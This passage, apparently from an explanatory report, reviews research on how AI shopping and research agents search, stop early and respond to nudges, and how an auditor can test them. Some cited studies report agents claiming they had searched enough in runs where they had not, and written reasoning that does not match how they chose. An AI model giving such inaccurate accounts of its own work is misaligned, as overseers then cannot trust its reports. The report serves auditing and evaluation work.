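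In the version of the game where the fee to look up one randomly chosen prize was cut to a third, people looked up that prize first in 94% of the games where it was also the most valuable, and in 57% of the games where it was not. In the games where it was not the most valuable, GPT-5 Mini started with it 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 86%, while GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people. Starting with the discounted prize isn't always a mistake, since a prize worth slightly less may be the better one to look up at a third of the fee. But the large differences between models show that some respond much more to the fee than others.

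The researchers also tested whether agents benefit from better information when the amount stays the same. They opened six cells at the start of each game, chosen at random, partly for their extreme values, or partly by a model of human search that picked the most useful ones. People's average earnings rose from 163 to 170 to 175 points as the cells became more informative, and GPT-5's rose from 172 to 177 to 180. GPT-4o Mini's stayed between about 130 and 138, which suggests it had trouble both using information and deciding how much to look up.

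The most extreme results come from older models. Without a nudge, the six newer models in the 2026 study earned about as much as people or slightly more. More reasoning also made the strongest models less sensitive to defaults. GPT-5 chose the default in 99% of games at its minimal reasoning setting, but at the medium setting it chose the default less often than people did. The medium setting cost about 100 times as much in these games. Prompting the models to reason step by step, or adding the example games, had little effect on how many cells they revealed.

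### Stopping on the first page

The basket game has at most 30 cells, but an online shop may have thousands of products. In ABxLab, Cherep and colleagues noticed that most agents decided quickly instead of scrolling for more information. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) examines early stopping in nine simulated marketplaces for products and services such as groceries, sneakers and short-term lodging. Each request combines fixed requirements, such as a price limit, with preferences for the highest or lowest value of an attribute. Exactly one product meets every requirement and is best on every preference. The agent browses the site until it places an order.

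Each task has a control version without steering and a steered version that adds eight common commercial practices, including sponsored placement, rankings that promote certain products, and prices that leave out necessary costs until late in the purchase. The products, their actual prices and the correct choice are the same in both. The main test had 52 tasks with about 70 products each, and models from five families attempted every task three times in each version. They bought the best product in 78.6% of control runs and 17.3% of steered runs.

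To test prominence on its own, Li and colleagues moved an inferior product from its normal position to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. With the product in its normal position, the agent visited it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. With the product in the sponsored slot, the agent visited it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. The 15 additional visits could explain at most 15 of the purchases, so at least 33 came from a change in what the agent did after seeing the product. The agent may have stopped before reaching a better product, or compared several and preferred the sponsored one. An auditor could distinguish these explanations by checking which other products the agent opened.

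Li and colleagues then built a larger shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model they tested, attempted five tasks ten times each with high reasoning effort. It bought the best product in 90% of control runs but in none of the 50 runs with steering, where it always stopped on the first page and bought another product that met the requirements. Pages averaged 24 products, so it had seen about 1% of the catalog. The control runs show that the model could solve the task, but it may not have searched more thoroughly in them, because the two versions of the shop also ranked the products differently.

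The agents' own comments did not help identify these failures. Li and colleagues reviewed 200 runs from across the benchmark and found that agents often said they had searched enough, in both successful and failed runs.

Even among the products it inspected, GPT-5.6 Sol did not always follow the request. In a separate test in the large shop, Li and colleagues named two preferences, such as low weight and long battery life for a laptop, and varied only their order. The model stopped within the first three pages in all 100 runs and never bought the best product. It bought the inspected product that was best on the first-named preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. This would fit a lexicographic rule if the agent treated the first preference as more important, although the request gave both equal weight.

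In other runs, agents found the best product but rejected it by mistake. Li and colleagues identified 23 cases in which the agent misread, forgot or misjudged a decisive fact, most often by confusing the list price with the full price. They also ran a test in which search results showed only the price of a product's basic configuration, while the price of the required configuration appeared on the product page. GPT-5.6 Terra bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, and each time it chose the one whose required configuration was priced only on the product page. An auditor would miss this error if the log recorded only that the agent had read "a price", so the log needs to show which price the agent read.

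More reasoning helped in the smaller shop, where GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate with steering rose from 51.7% at low effort to 90.0% at high effort. But high effort did not prevent any of the 50 failures in the larger shop. A verification tool was much more effective. Before buying, the agent could call it to justify that it had searched enough and to check whether missing facts could change its choice. With this tool alone, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 67% of runs in the larger shop, and in 80% when it also wrote down the user's requirements and preferences before browsing. Putting similar advice in the prompt raised the rate to only 13%, even though it nearly doubled the number of steps agents took. These percentages come from 15 runs each, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the main problem was deciding when to stop searching.

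### Where in the list agents look

Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, reached a seemingly different conclusion from 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models. The agents searched more extensively than human shoppers did in field data. Like people, they were less likely to inspect lower-ranked products, but the effect was weaker for the agents.

The two studies are compatible because an agent can search more than a person and still not search enough. An agent that opens ten products when a shopper opens two will still miss the best product if it is on page 40. The marketplaces also differ. CAVEAT uses eight methods at once to try to steer the agent, which makes it a stress test rather than an estimate of how agents do in ordinary shops. Wadi and Ma's human data came from the field, so the different settings may account for part of the gap between people and agents.

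Wadi and Ma also found that agents inspected products in the middle of a list least often. They compare this to the "lost-in-the-middle" effect, in which language models make less use of information in the middle of a long text than at its beginning or end. More reasoning reduced the disadvantage of middle products in every model that had it. A product's position affected the final choice mainly at lower levels of reasoning.

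A single trend line from first to last could therefore mislead an auditor. Suppose an agent opens the top three suppliers and the bottom three in a list of twelve. A straight line fitted to its look-ups would be flat, suggesting that position didn't matter, even though the agent ignored the six suppliers in the middle. After shuffling the suppliers between runs, the auditor should calculate the inspection rate separately for each position.

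### Settling on one option too early

Agents can also settle too soon when they choose repeatedly and learn from the results. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent delegate arithmetic questions to one of two other agents for 50 rounds. Agent A answered correctly with probability 0.6 and agent B with probability 0.5. The deciding agent didn't know these probabilities, but before each decision it saw how often it had used each agent and how well each had done. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each took the deciding role in 30 separate runs.

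All three models tended to choose one agent almost every time, usually settling on it within the first few rounds. In some runs they settled on A, and in others on B. For comparison, Choi and colleagues used a standard algorithm called Upper Confidence Bound, which adds a bonus to each agent's success rate and chooses the agent with the higher total. The bonus shrinks the more often an agent has been tried, so the algorithm continues to test the less familiar agent while that agent's record is short. In most runs, the algorithm tried both agents and then mainly used A.

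Early results can mislead the deciding agent. Suppose it tries A and B once each and from then on uses the one with the higher success rate. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance that A fails and B succeeds. The agent will then use B forever, however often B fails, because B's success rate will stay above zero while A, which never gets another question, stays at zero. Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for this kind of rule by constructing a case in which its total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

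The difference between A and B is hard to detect, so an agent that chose B for most of a run didn't necessarily explore too little. Even if the deciding agent gave each of them 25 questions, A would have the better record only about 72% of the time. Using B for all 50 rounds also loses only five correct answers on average. But the models stopped testing the alternative after a few rounds, before they had enough results for A or B to justify stopping, which is better evidence of a fault.

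Telling the models to explore more did not solve the problem. In further experiments with larger groups of agents, Choi and colleagues instructed the models to balance testing unfamiliar agents against using the best one so far. The models often did worse than random choice. A method that added an explicit bonus for uncertainty did much better.

In this task, a look-up and a choice are the same action, because the agent learns about another agent only by using it. Similarly, an agent might buy a part from a supplier to find out how quickly it delivers. The auditor can't assess the agent from a single purchase, and should keep a log across purchases that shows how many times the agent tried each supplier before settling on one.

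### Finding, testing and choosing

An agent that misses the best option may have never found it, found it but not examined it, or examined it and rejected it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) recorded enough of each search to distinguish these cases. Its tasks come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a language model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. For each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, an agent had to find the best match among 131,072 features. The researchers compared its answer with a feature experts had selected.

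The agent wrote short texts and submitted them through a tool, which could either return the features that responded most strongly or measure specific features that the agent named. The log therefore separates retrieval from testing. Tan and colleagues ran ten agents three times on each task, without a limit on the number of steps. The overall score combines how strongly a feature responds to the concept, how well it distinguishes the concept from similar texts, and how much it changes the model's output when the researchers amplify it. Here are the averages for five of the agents:

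| Agent | Retrieval calls | Test calls | Features tested | Runs that returned to retrieval after testing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 32.0 | 16.7% | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 80.2 | 61.7% | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 13.6 | 36.7% | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.2 | 13.5 | 67.3 | 88.3% | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8 | 5.2 | 20.2 | 65.0% | 57.3 |

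Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the expert's feature about equally often and had nearly the same overall score (the experts' features scored 85.6), but they searched differently. Opus 5 tested about six times as many features. It often wrote new texts to test the expert's feature, without knowing it was the expert's, before choosing or rejecting it. Sonnet 5 often retrieved the same feature but passed over it without testing it, relying on the initial ranking.

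The two patterns call for different remedies. Sonnet 5 might improve if it had to test every promising feature before choosing. For Opus 5, the auditor would need to find out why the model rejected a good feature after testing it. The auditor could not see this difference from the score or the number of correct answers.

Testing more features did not reliably lead to a better score. Across all ten agents, the rank correlation between the number of features tested and the score was below 0.2. The choice of tests and how the agents interpreted them mattered more. In a task about cats, Opus 5 found a feature that responded strongly to sentences about cats, then tested it with "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". The feature responded to those too, so Opus 5 correctly concluded that it detected the letters "cat" rather than the animal. In a task about Portuguese, the same model ran the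 right test, comparing an English sentence with its Portuguese translation, but ignored the result and submitted the feature even though it had responded more strongly to the English (4.50) than to the Portuguese (3.81).

An auditor can separate these failures by counting how many runs pass each stage. Suppose the best supplier appears in the results in 90 of 100 runs, and the agent opens its details in 60 and buys from it in 50. The agent fails to find the supplier in 10 runs, passes over it in 30, and rejects it after opening its details in 10. Its main fault would be failing to examine suppliers it had already found.

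### Better inference without much better search

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that separates how well a decision maker gathers evidence from how well it uses it. The player has four buttons, and each press produces red or green. One button produces red with probability 0.9, and the others with probability 0.5. A game allows between 2 and 15 presses, after which the player must name the button that favors red. Some buttons are unavailable in each round, and the player doesn't know how many rounds there will be.

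At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the right one. If button A produces red, Bayes' rule raises its probability to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 37.5%. If it produces green, its probability drops to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 6.25%. One green result nearly rules a button out, whereas one red result is only weak evidence for it. A player has to account for this difference when choosing the next button and when interpreting results.

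Guiomar and colleagues measured the two skills by replacing parts of each player's decision process. They first kept the player's button presses but chose the final answer with Bayes' rule. The resulting gain in the success rate is the inference loss. They then replaced the presses too, using a program trained to choose informative buttons, and called the additional gain the sampling loss. If a player succeeded in 55% of games, using Bayes' rule raised that to 68%, and replacing the presses as well raised it to 75%, the inference loss would be 13 percentage points and the sampling loss 7.

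The researchers collected 4,600 games from 46 people and more than 55,000 from language models. People succeeded in about 61% of games, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. Longer reasoning considerably reduced the models' inference loss but improved their sampling only modestly. Some reasoning models used evidence at least as well as people. The best models sampled nearly as well as the lower three quarters of human players, but the top quarter were much better.

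Models with little or no reasoning gained almost nothing from longer games, even though longer games gave them more evidence. An auditor who judged them only by how much they looked up would give them credit for information they did not use. When an agent chooses among suppliers, an auditor can apply the company's scoring weights to the cells the agent read and check whether it chose the supplier with the highest expected total. If it didn't, more look-ups might not improve its choices.

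The models included GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which have newer successors. The human players were competing live, which may have made them more careful than usual. The models sometimes chose an unavailable button or gave an invalid answer, especially while sampling, whereas the graphical version of the game prevented people from doing so.

### Which findings recur across models

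The best-supported finding is that how a website or tool presents options can influence an agent's search and choice. This effect appears in the basket game, in all five model families in CAVEAT and in Wadi and Ma's shopping sessions. Its strength varies greatly with the model and the amount of reasoning.

Agents also stopped searching too early in several tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo looked up almost nothing, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not leave the first page. But the most striking result, the 50 failures out of 50, comes from one model on five tasks in one simulated shop. Choi and colleagues found early lock-in in all three models they tested, but mainly in one simple task, and the newest of those models was GPT-5.

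The evidence that agents overpay for information is older. GPT-4o Mini is the clearest case, while the newer models in the basket game earned about as much as people. Agents may still read too much when look-ups are free, since the more capable models in PrivacyPeek tended to acquire more personal data than their tasks required.

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 are recent models, but the difference between them was observed on only one kind of research task, so an auditor shouldn't assume that Sonnet 5 would also leave promising suppliers unexamined. The modest effect of reasoning on sampling held across many models, but it was observed in only one game. CAVEAT partly supports this finding, because high reasoning effort improved GPT-5.6 Sol's choices among about 70 products but didn't make it search beyond the first page of 2,112.

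## Testing whether inspected information was used

An agent can read a value without using it to choose. To test whether a value influenced the choice, an auditor can change the value and run the choice again. If the agent now tends to choose a different option, the value had some influence.

The two agents described earlier leave identical logs and buy from A, one choosing by weighted sum and the other by price alone. The auditor lowers A's delivery score from 5 to 2 and leaves the other fifteen cells unchanged. A's weighted sum falls from 6.9 to 6.3, below the 6.6 of B and C, so the first agent should switch to B or C, while the second should still buy from A.

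A smaller change would not distinguish the two agents. With a delivery score of 4, A's total would be 6.7, and both agents would still choose A. The auditor should therefore calculate what each candidate strategy would choose after a change, and use a change that leads them to different choices.

### Comparison runs

One switched choice proves little. The auditor needs runs with no change, which show how much the choice varies by itself, and runs with a change to a cell that the agent doesn't read. Here are invented results for an agent that reads A's delivery score but not B's warranty score, with 100 runs in each condition:

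| Change | Runs in which the agent chose A |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| A's delivery score lowered from 5 to 2 | 45 |
| B's warranty score raised from 6 to 10 | 78 |

Lowering the delivery score reduced purchases from A by 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. With 20 runs per condition, the margin would be about 28 points. The warranty change would make B the best supplier, with a total of 7.0, so it should have changed the agent's choice if the agent had somehow learned of it. The 2-point difference is well within what chance could produce.

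An agent may open a cell in some runs and skip it in others. The cell's value is hidden until the agent opens it, so changing the value can't affect whether the agent opens the cell. The auditor can therefore limit the comparison to runs in which the agent opened it. Selecting runs by what the agent did afterward, such as how many more cells it read, could bias the comparison because the changed value may have affected that behavior.

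The auditor can also copy a run up to the look-up, insert the changed value, and let the agent continue. The original and changed runs then share the same earlier search, which removes some of the random variation. But the result applies only to that earlier search, so the auditor should repeat the test with several runs.

Combining the log with the test gives four possible results:

| | Changing the value moves the choice | Changing the value doesn't move the choice |
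|---|---|---|
| The agent inspected the cell | The agent used the value | The test found no influence |
| The agent did not inspect the cell | The value reached the agent another way, or the log is incomplete | Nothing suggests that the value reached the agent |

An agent may have used a value it inspected even if the test detects no influence. If A's own page and a public register both confirm that A has a safety certificate, changing one may have no effect because the other still supports the purchase, so the auditor should also test changing both. The size and direction of the change matter too. An agent that checks whether a certificate is valid will choose A whether the certificate has one year left or three, but should reject A if it has expired. The look-up was useful even if the real certificate was valid and the choice stayed the same.

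If changing a cell logged as unread changes the agent's choice, the auditor should check the record before drawing conclusions about the agent, because a search result may have shown the value without the log marking it as given. The test doesn't detect knowledge the agent had before the search, since changing a database entry doesn't change that knowledge.

### What moved the choices of shopping agents

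Cherep and colleagues ran this kind of test in more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, using ABxLab, the program that alters web pages before an agent receives them. They paired products from the same category whose ratings differed by at most 10 percentage points and whose prices differed by at most 50%. In some trials they added a nudge under one product's title, such as an expert recommendation or a claim that it was a best seller. Fifty pairs, ten nudge texts and three conditions (no nudge, a nudge on one product, or a nudge on the other) gave 1,500 trials per model in the main experiment.

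They then estimated how much each property raised or lowered the probability that the agent would choose a product. These are the effects in percentage points for six of the models and for people, with asterisks for statistically significant effects:

| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.7* | 61.8* | 24.5* | 13.4* |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6* | 15.2* | 7.7* |
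| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7* | 32.5* | 37.2* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8* | 33.8* | 31.2* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7* | 30.2* | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8* | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9* |

Fifteen of the 17 models significantly favored the higher-rated product, and 13 significantly favored the cheaper one. GPT-4.1 Nano responded to almost nothing except which product it viewed first. Because the prompt required it to visit both pages, its log could look thorough even though neither rating nor price had a detectable effect on its choice.

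Cherep and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of products that had equal ratings. Price then had a much larger effect on most models, rising from 24.5 to 75.5 points for GPT-5 and from 30.2 to 93.2 for Llama 4 Maverick. Next they changed the displayed prices to be equal too, and the product that had originally been cheaper no longer had a significant advantage with any model. This control shows that the agents had responded to the displayed price rather than to some other difference between cheap and expensive products.

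When ratings and prices were both equal, the effect of a nudge on GPT-5 rose to 53.3 points. An auditor who tested nudges only on products with different ratings would have found a much smaller effect. The researchers suggest that agents decide by rating if they can, then by price, then by nudges. This resembles the lexicographic rule, although in the main experiment most agents gave some weight to price even when the ratings differed.

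Another experiment, with six models, added instructions about the user. When the agents were told that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the nudge effect almost disappeared. When they were told that the user valued such recommendations highly, they followed the nudge nearly every time and mostly disregarded price and rating. Whether a cell influences the choice can therefore depend on the prompt, which is another reason to test with the company's own prompt.

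The human figures come from 30 people who each made 50 choices among the same pairs. Only the nudge effect was significant, but with so few people the other effects could be considerably larger or smaller than estimated. The human choices are also not a standard of correctness. The agents had to choose "the best product", and preferring the higher-rated of two similarly priced products is a reasonable way to do that, while choosing a product because its page was opened first is much harder to defend.

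### Position, badges and small differences

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tests what influences an agent's choice without any look-ups. Agents saw a screenshot of eight products, in two rows of four, that contained everything they needed to choose. In each of 500 trials per product category, the researchers randomly shuffled the positions, assigned badges (sponsored, overall pick, or only a few left in stock), and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Because these features were set at random, the researchers could attribute differences in how often an agent chose a product to them.

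They estimated a utility *U* for each product, adding up the effects of its position, badges, price, rating and reviews, and a constant for the product itself. The probability of choosing product *j* is then

P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / [exp(*U*₁) + … + exp(*U*₈)]

All three models tested in this way preferred the top row, but they favored different columns. The estimates imply that if the eight products were otherwise identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the top left one about 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% if position didn't matter. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose that product about 11% of the time and the one to its right about 27% of the time. The models also penalized sponsored products and favored those with an "overall pick" badge.

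Telling the agent to ignore position did not significantly reduce position's effect, which also persisted when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain data list. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. An auditor should therefore repeat these tests whenever the provider changes the model, even if the company's prompt and tools stay the same.

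Allouah and colleagues also gave agents choices with one correct answer, in which all products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or better rated. With a 1% discount, GPT-4o failed to choose the cheaper product in more than 25% of trials. A 10% discount greatly reduced these failures. When one product's rating was 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials. All the relevant values were on the screen, so these failures are direct evidence that the agents sometimes did not use a visible difference.

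In ABxLab, by contrast, price differences affected choices once they were noticeable, but larger differences had little additional effect. Together, the two results suggest a threshold, as in the lexicographic semi-order, whereas a strict weighted sum would count every difference in proportion to its size. But the studies used different tasks and partly different models, so an auditor who wants to establish a threshold should change one value in several steps and find where the agent's choices begin to change.

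### Evidence that agents retrieve but don't use

Shopping choices usually depend on a few short values, but a research agent may retrieve pages of text and use only one sentence, or none. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) examined whether agents used the documents they retrieved on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions for which annotators had already marked the documents that support each answer. It counted a supporting document as used if its evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds.

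By this measure, DeepSeek v3.2 used 32.2% of the supporting evidence it retrieved, Kimi-K2.5 31.5%, MiniMax M2.5 30.8% and GLM-5.1 24.7%. More than half of each model's search queries were built around information that first appeared in its own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. The researchers conclude that agents often guess an answer and then search for confirmation.

The usage figures could be too low. An agent may rely on evidence without writing it down, and a second document with the same fact may add nothing to the first. An auditor could test whether the agent used a retrieved document by altering a fact in it and checking whether the answer changes.

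Fan and colleagues ran a related intervention. They removed the supporting documents from the search index and left only irrelevant and misleading ones. Without any tools, six models on average answered 26.1% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When they could search the reduced index, the average fell to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. Agents that ignored search results would have scored about the same in both conditions, so the unhelpful results evidently drew the models away from answers they could have given unaided. An agent can therefore be misled by search results even if it neglects useful evidence.

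The team then wrote 335 new questions, each requiring a fact published within the previous 90 days. Without search tools, every model answered fewer than 2% correctly. An auditor can use recent facts in the same way to make sure a correct value came from a look-up.

Logs from everyday use show how often agents' queries pick up words from documents they have retrieved. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to a research search engine between June and December 2025. The search engine covers a fixed collection of web pages, so the researchers could repeat the queries and reconstruct what the agents had received. For each new query, they calculated the share of newly added words that appeared in the documents retrieved so far.

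Suppose an agent searches for "supplier A delivery" and then for "supplier A warranty ISO 9001". The second query adds three words, "warranty", "ISO" and "9001". If "ISO" and "9001" appeared on a page from the first search, the share of new words found in earlier results is two thirds. In the logs, this share averaged 54%, or 49% when the researchers counted only the most recent search. The share was 78% for queries that narrowed the previous one and 21% for queries that nearly repeated it.

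The figure for repeated queries is low partly because a query that adds no new words scores zero by definition. Ning and colleagues also warn that an agent with a low share may have paraphrased the evidence rather than ignored it, and that a high share doesn't prove that the evidence caused the new query. Common words will turn up in long documents by chance. The logs also contain no final answers, so they can't show whether the evidence affected a decision.

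The average of 54% is compatible with Fan and colleagues' finding that most queries came from the model's own ideas, because a model may generate a word independently even when that word appears in a document it has already retrieved. Both methods infer influence by comparing texts, so they are suitable for finding suspicious runs in a large log. The auditor can then test those runs by changing the evidence.

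### Stated reasons

Agents often explain their choices, and auditors would save a lot of work if they could rely on those explanations. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust people's explanations of their own choices. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in an influential paper that people are largely unaware of what drives most of their choices and construct explanations afterwards.

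*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favorable conclusion. In each of three studies, about 300 people each made 100 choices between two homes or two films that varied on nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained each person's choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies with homes, and 0.57 in the study with films.

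Part of this agreement came from people who had used only one attribute and just had to name it. Without them, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People described their method less reliably than their weights. Those who had used a given rule of thumb were about twice as likely to report it as those who hadn't, so many of these reports could still have been wrong.

People could also have worked out their weights by looking back at their own choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed the choices to other people and paid them for accurate estimates of the weights. These observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices, which suggests that the choosers had some direct knowledge of how they had decided.

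An auditor can run the same test on an agent. The agent makes 100 choices among suppliers whose attributes are varied at random, then states how much weight it gave each attribute. The auditor compares these stated weights with the weights estimated from its choices. A fresh copy of the same model acts as the observer and is given the agent's choices but not its reasoning. If the copy estimates the weights as accurately as the agent reports them, the agent's account adds no information beyond the choices themselves. The results for people may not hold for agents, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation from the text in its context whether or not that explanation is right.

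In ABxLab, Cherep and colleagues had GPT-4o read the agents' thoughts and notes and mark whether they mentioned the price, rating or nudge. Overall, the mentions agreed well with the measured effects. But the apparent hierarchy of rating, price and nudge was hard to see in the texts, and GPT-4o often put the deciding factor under "other". The researchers consider the experimental effects more reliable, because an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it decided. In one sample run, the agent copied into its notes that a product could not be returned. This shows that the agent had seen the warning, but testing whether the warning mattered would require a run without it.

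Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models' intentions about search in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose experiments in small batches to find the best combination of, for example, chemicals, temperature and concentration. Another model then rated how strongly each reasoning text expressed an intention to explore.

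The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning texts. But the strength of their intention to explore did not correlate with how rare the chosen combinations were or how much they differed from earlier ones, and it had only a weak positive correlation with how much of the remaining space they covered. The models tended to choose combinations similar to those already in their context.

Akke and colleagues call this a gap in competence rather than a lack of sincerity. The models generally selected the options they had described as promising (a correlation of 0.76), but their texts were a poor guide to how much new information those selections would bring. When the researchers gave the models a statistical tool and removed the earlier results from the prompt, the models' exploration matched their stated intentions more closely.

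A supplier agent might similarly write that it will consider a wider range of suppliers and then open three much like the first. The auditor should judge the search by the agent's look-ups and use what the agent writes to decide what to check. For example, if the agent claims to have weighed delivery time, the auditor can change the delivery-time cell next.

### Look-ups after the decision

An agent may settle on supplier A after reading the prices and then read the other twelve cells without seriously considering another supplier. Its log would still show that it read every cell. The provisional choices described earlier can show when the agent first preferred A, but the auditor also needs to know whether later evidence could still have changed that preference.

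To test this, the auditor can give the agent the same sixteen values in two orders, with a very poor delivery score for A near the beginning or near the end. An agent that computes a weighted sum should choose the same supplier either way. If the poor score moves 40% of choices away from A when it comes early but only 5% when it comes late, the agent had probably chosen a supplier before the end. Position in the text could also produce this difference, so the auditor should try the same two positions with a score that counts against another supplier.

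In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs of settling in a language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent what it has read and written. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for evidence. They measured how similar the hidden states at the fourth step were across a question's ten runs, and compared this with how much the runs varied in length.

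Runs varied less on questions with more similar hidden states (a correlation of −0.35). The pattern also appeared in two other models and on a second set of questions. Similarity measured from three partial runs per question could predict fairly well which questions would produce stable behavior.

But Mehta and Datta caution that the measure detects stability, not correctness. Questions the agent answered correctly had similar scores to questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. The runs may also have been alike only because they retrieved the same documents. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted stable behavior better than the hidden states did (−0.63), and once the researchers controlled for it, the hidden states did not significantly improve the prediction. On the harder half of the questions, the hidden states were not associated with stable behavior even without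 this control.

The experiment also doesn't show an agent making a decision and then rejecting better evidence within a single run, so it can't establish that the agent decided too early. An auditor would need access to hidden states, which providers of commercial models rarely give. Changing the evidence that arrives late in a run is a more direct test and requires only control over the tool results.

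### When the order of search changes the choice

The order in which a decision maker reads values can affect the choice even when the values stay the same. Reeck, Wall and Johnson (2017), in *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice*, studied decisions between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. People who compared amount with amount and delay with delay were more willing to wait than people who read each option as a whole. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to conditions that unobtrusively encouraged one pattern or the other. Those encouraged to compare attribute by attribute were also more patient. Most participants reported that the manipulation had not changed their behavior.

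An auditor can run a similar experiment by having the agent read one supplier at a time in some runs and one attribute at a time in others, then comparing its choices. Because the interface may influence the purchase, a test that changes attribute values should use the same tool and layout in every condition.

A changed value can also redirect the search. An agent that finds A delivers slowly may open the delivery times of B and C, which it would otherwise have skipped, and buy from C. The changed value then affects the choice partly through what the agent reads next. To measure that part, the auditor can run a version in which the agent receives the changed value but must choose using only the cells it read in the original run. Suppose A's share falls from 80% to 45% when the agent can continue searching, but only to 65% when it can't. Then 15 points of the 35-point drop don't depend on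 further look-ups, and the other 20 come from the additional search.

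## Whether deliberation time predicts error

An inspection log also shows how long each run lasted. If length reliably predicted error, a company could pick out the risky purchases without examining what the agent had looked up. Long runs could plausibly be worse, because the agent was stuck, or better, because it was checking carefully.

### Seconds, tokens, steps and look-ups

Run 12 in the invented log shown earlier lasted 13.8 seconds and used 440 reasoning tokens. The agent took five steps, in which it requested five cells and received four. These figures all measure how much the agent did before choosing, but each also depends on factors unrelated to deliberation.

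Seconds include the time the agent spends waiting for the server. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics processor and varied the number of requests it received at once:

| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until the answer arrived | 39.4 s | 87.4 s |
| Average tokens per answer | 1,359 | 1,430 |
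| Tokens per second for each answer | 35.8 | 17.4 |

The answers became about 5% longer but took more than twice as long to arrive. If an auditor tested easy purchases at night and difficult ones in the afternoon, the effect of server load could look like an effect of difficulty. The software around the model also adds delays. In another of the team's experiments, preparing and spacing out requests took a median of 4.6 seconds before each one was sent.

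Reasoning token counts are much less sensitive to server load than elapsed time is. But models split text into tokens differently, so an auditor shouldn't compare counts between models. Counts also vary from run to run. Arthur (2026) ran GPT-OSS-20B 25 times on the same problems in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, and one standard deviation corresponded to a factor of about 1.5 in length. A run that reaches its token limit may also end without an answer, and it then counts as both long and wrong. In a large medical study, MiroThinker 1.5 30B reached its limit of 32,000 tokens in 13% of evaluations.

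The number of steps and look-ups depends on the interface, because an agent may send parallel calls and one call may return many cells. A failed request also adds a step without adding information. In Feng and colleagues' customer service tasks, the number of tool calls barely differed between successful and failed runs.

For one agent with fixed tools, reasoning tokens are usually the best main measure, with seconds used only to judge the effects of delay. Tokens produced after the last look-up are worth counting separately because the agent can't have used them to plan further searches. In run 12, the agent produced 205 of its 440 tokens in the turn in which it chose.

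### Three questions about long runs

An auditor who compares long and short runs may want to know whether harder problems take longer, whether the longer attempts at the same problem are more often wrong, or whether making the agent deliberate longer would change its accuracy. These questions can have different answers, and a simple comparison of all long runs with all short runs doesn't settle any of them. Suppose an agent makes 200 choices, half of them easy and half hard:

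| Problems | Short runs | Correct | Long runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 90% | 20 | 95% |
| Hard | 20 | 40% | 80 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 80% | 100 | 59% |

The long runs were more accurate on both easy and hard problems but less accurate overall, because 80 of the 100 long runs were attempts at hard problems, compared with 20 of the short runs. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If half of the runs of each length had been on hard problems, the short runs would have been correct 65% of the time and the long runs 72.5%. A company that saw only the overall accuracy might limit deliberation and lose some of its best runs.

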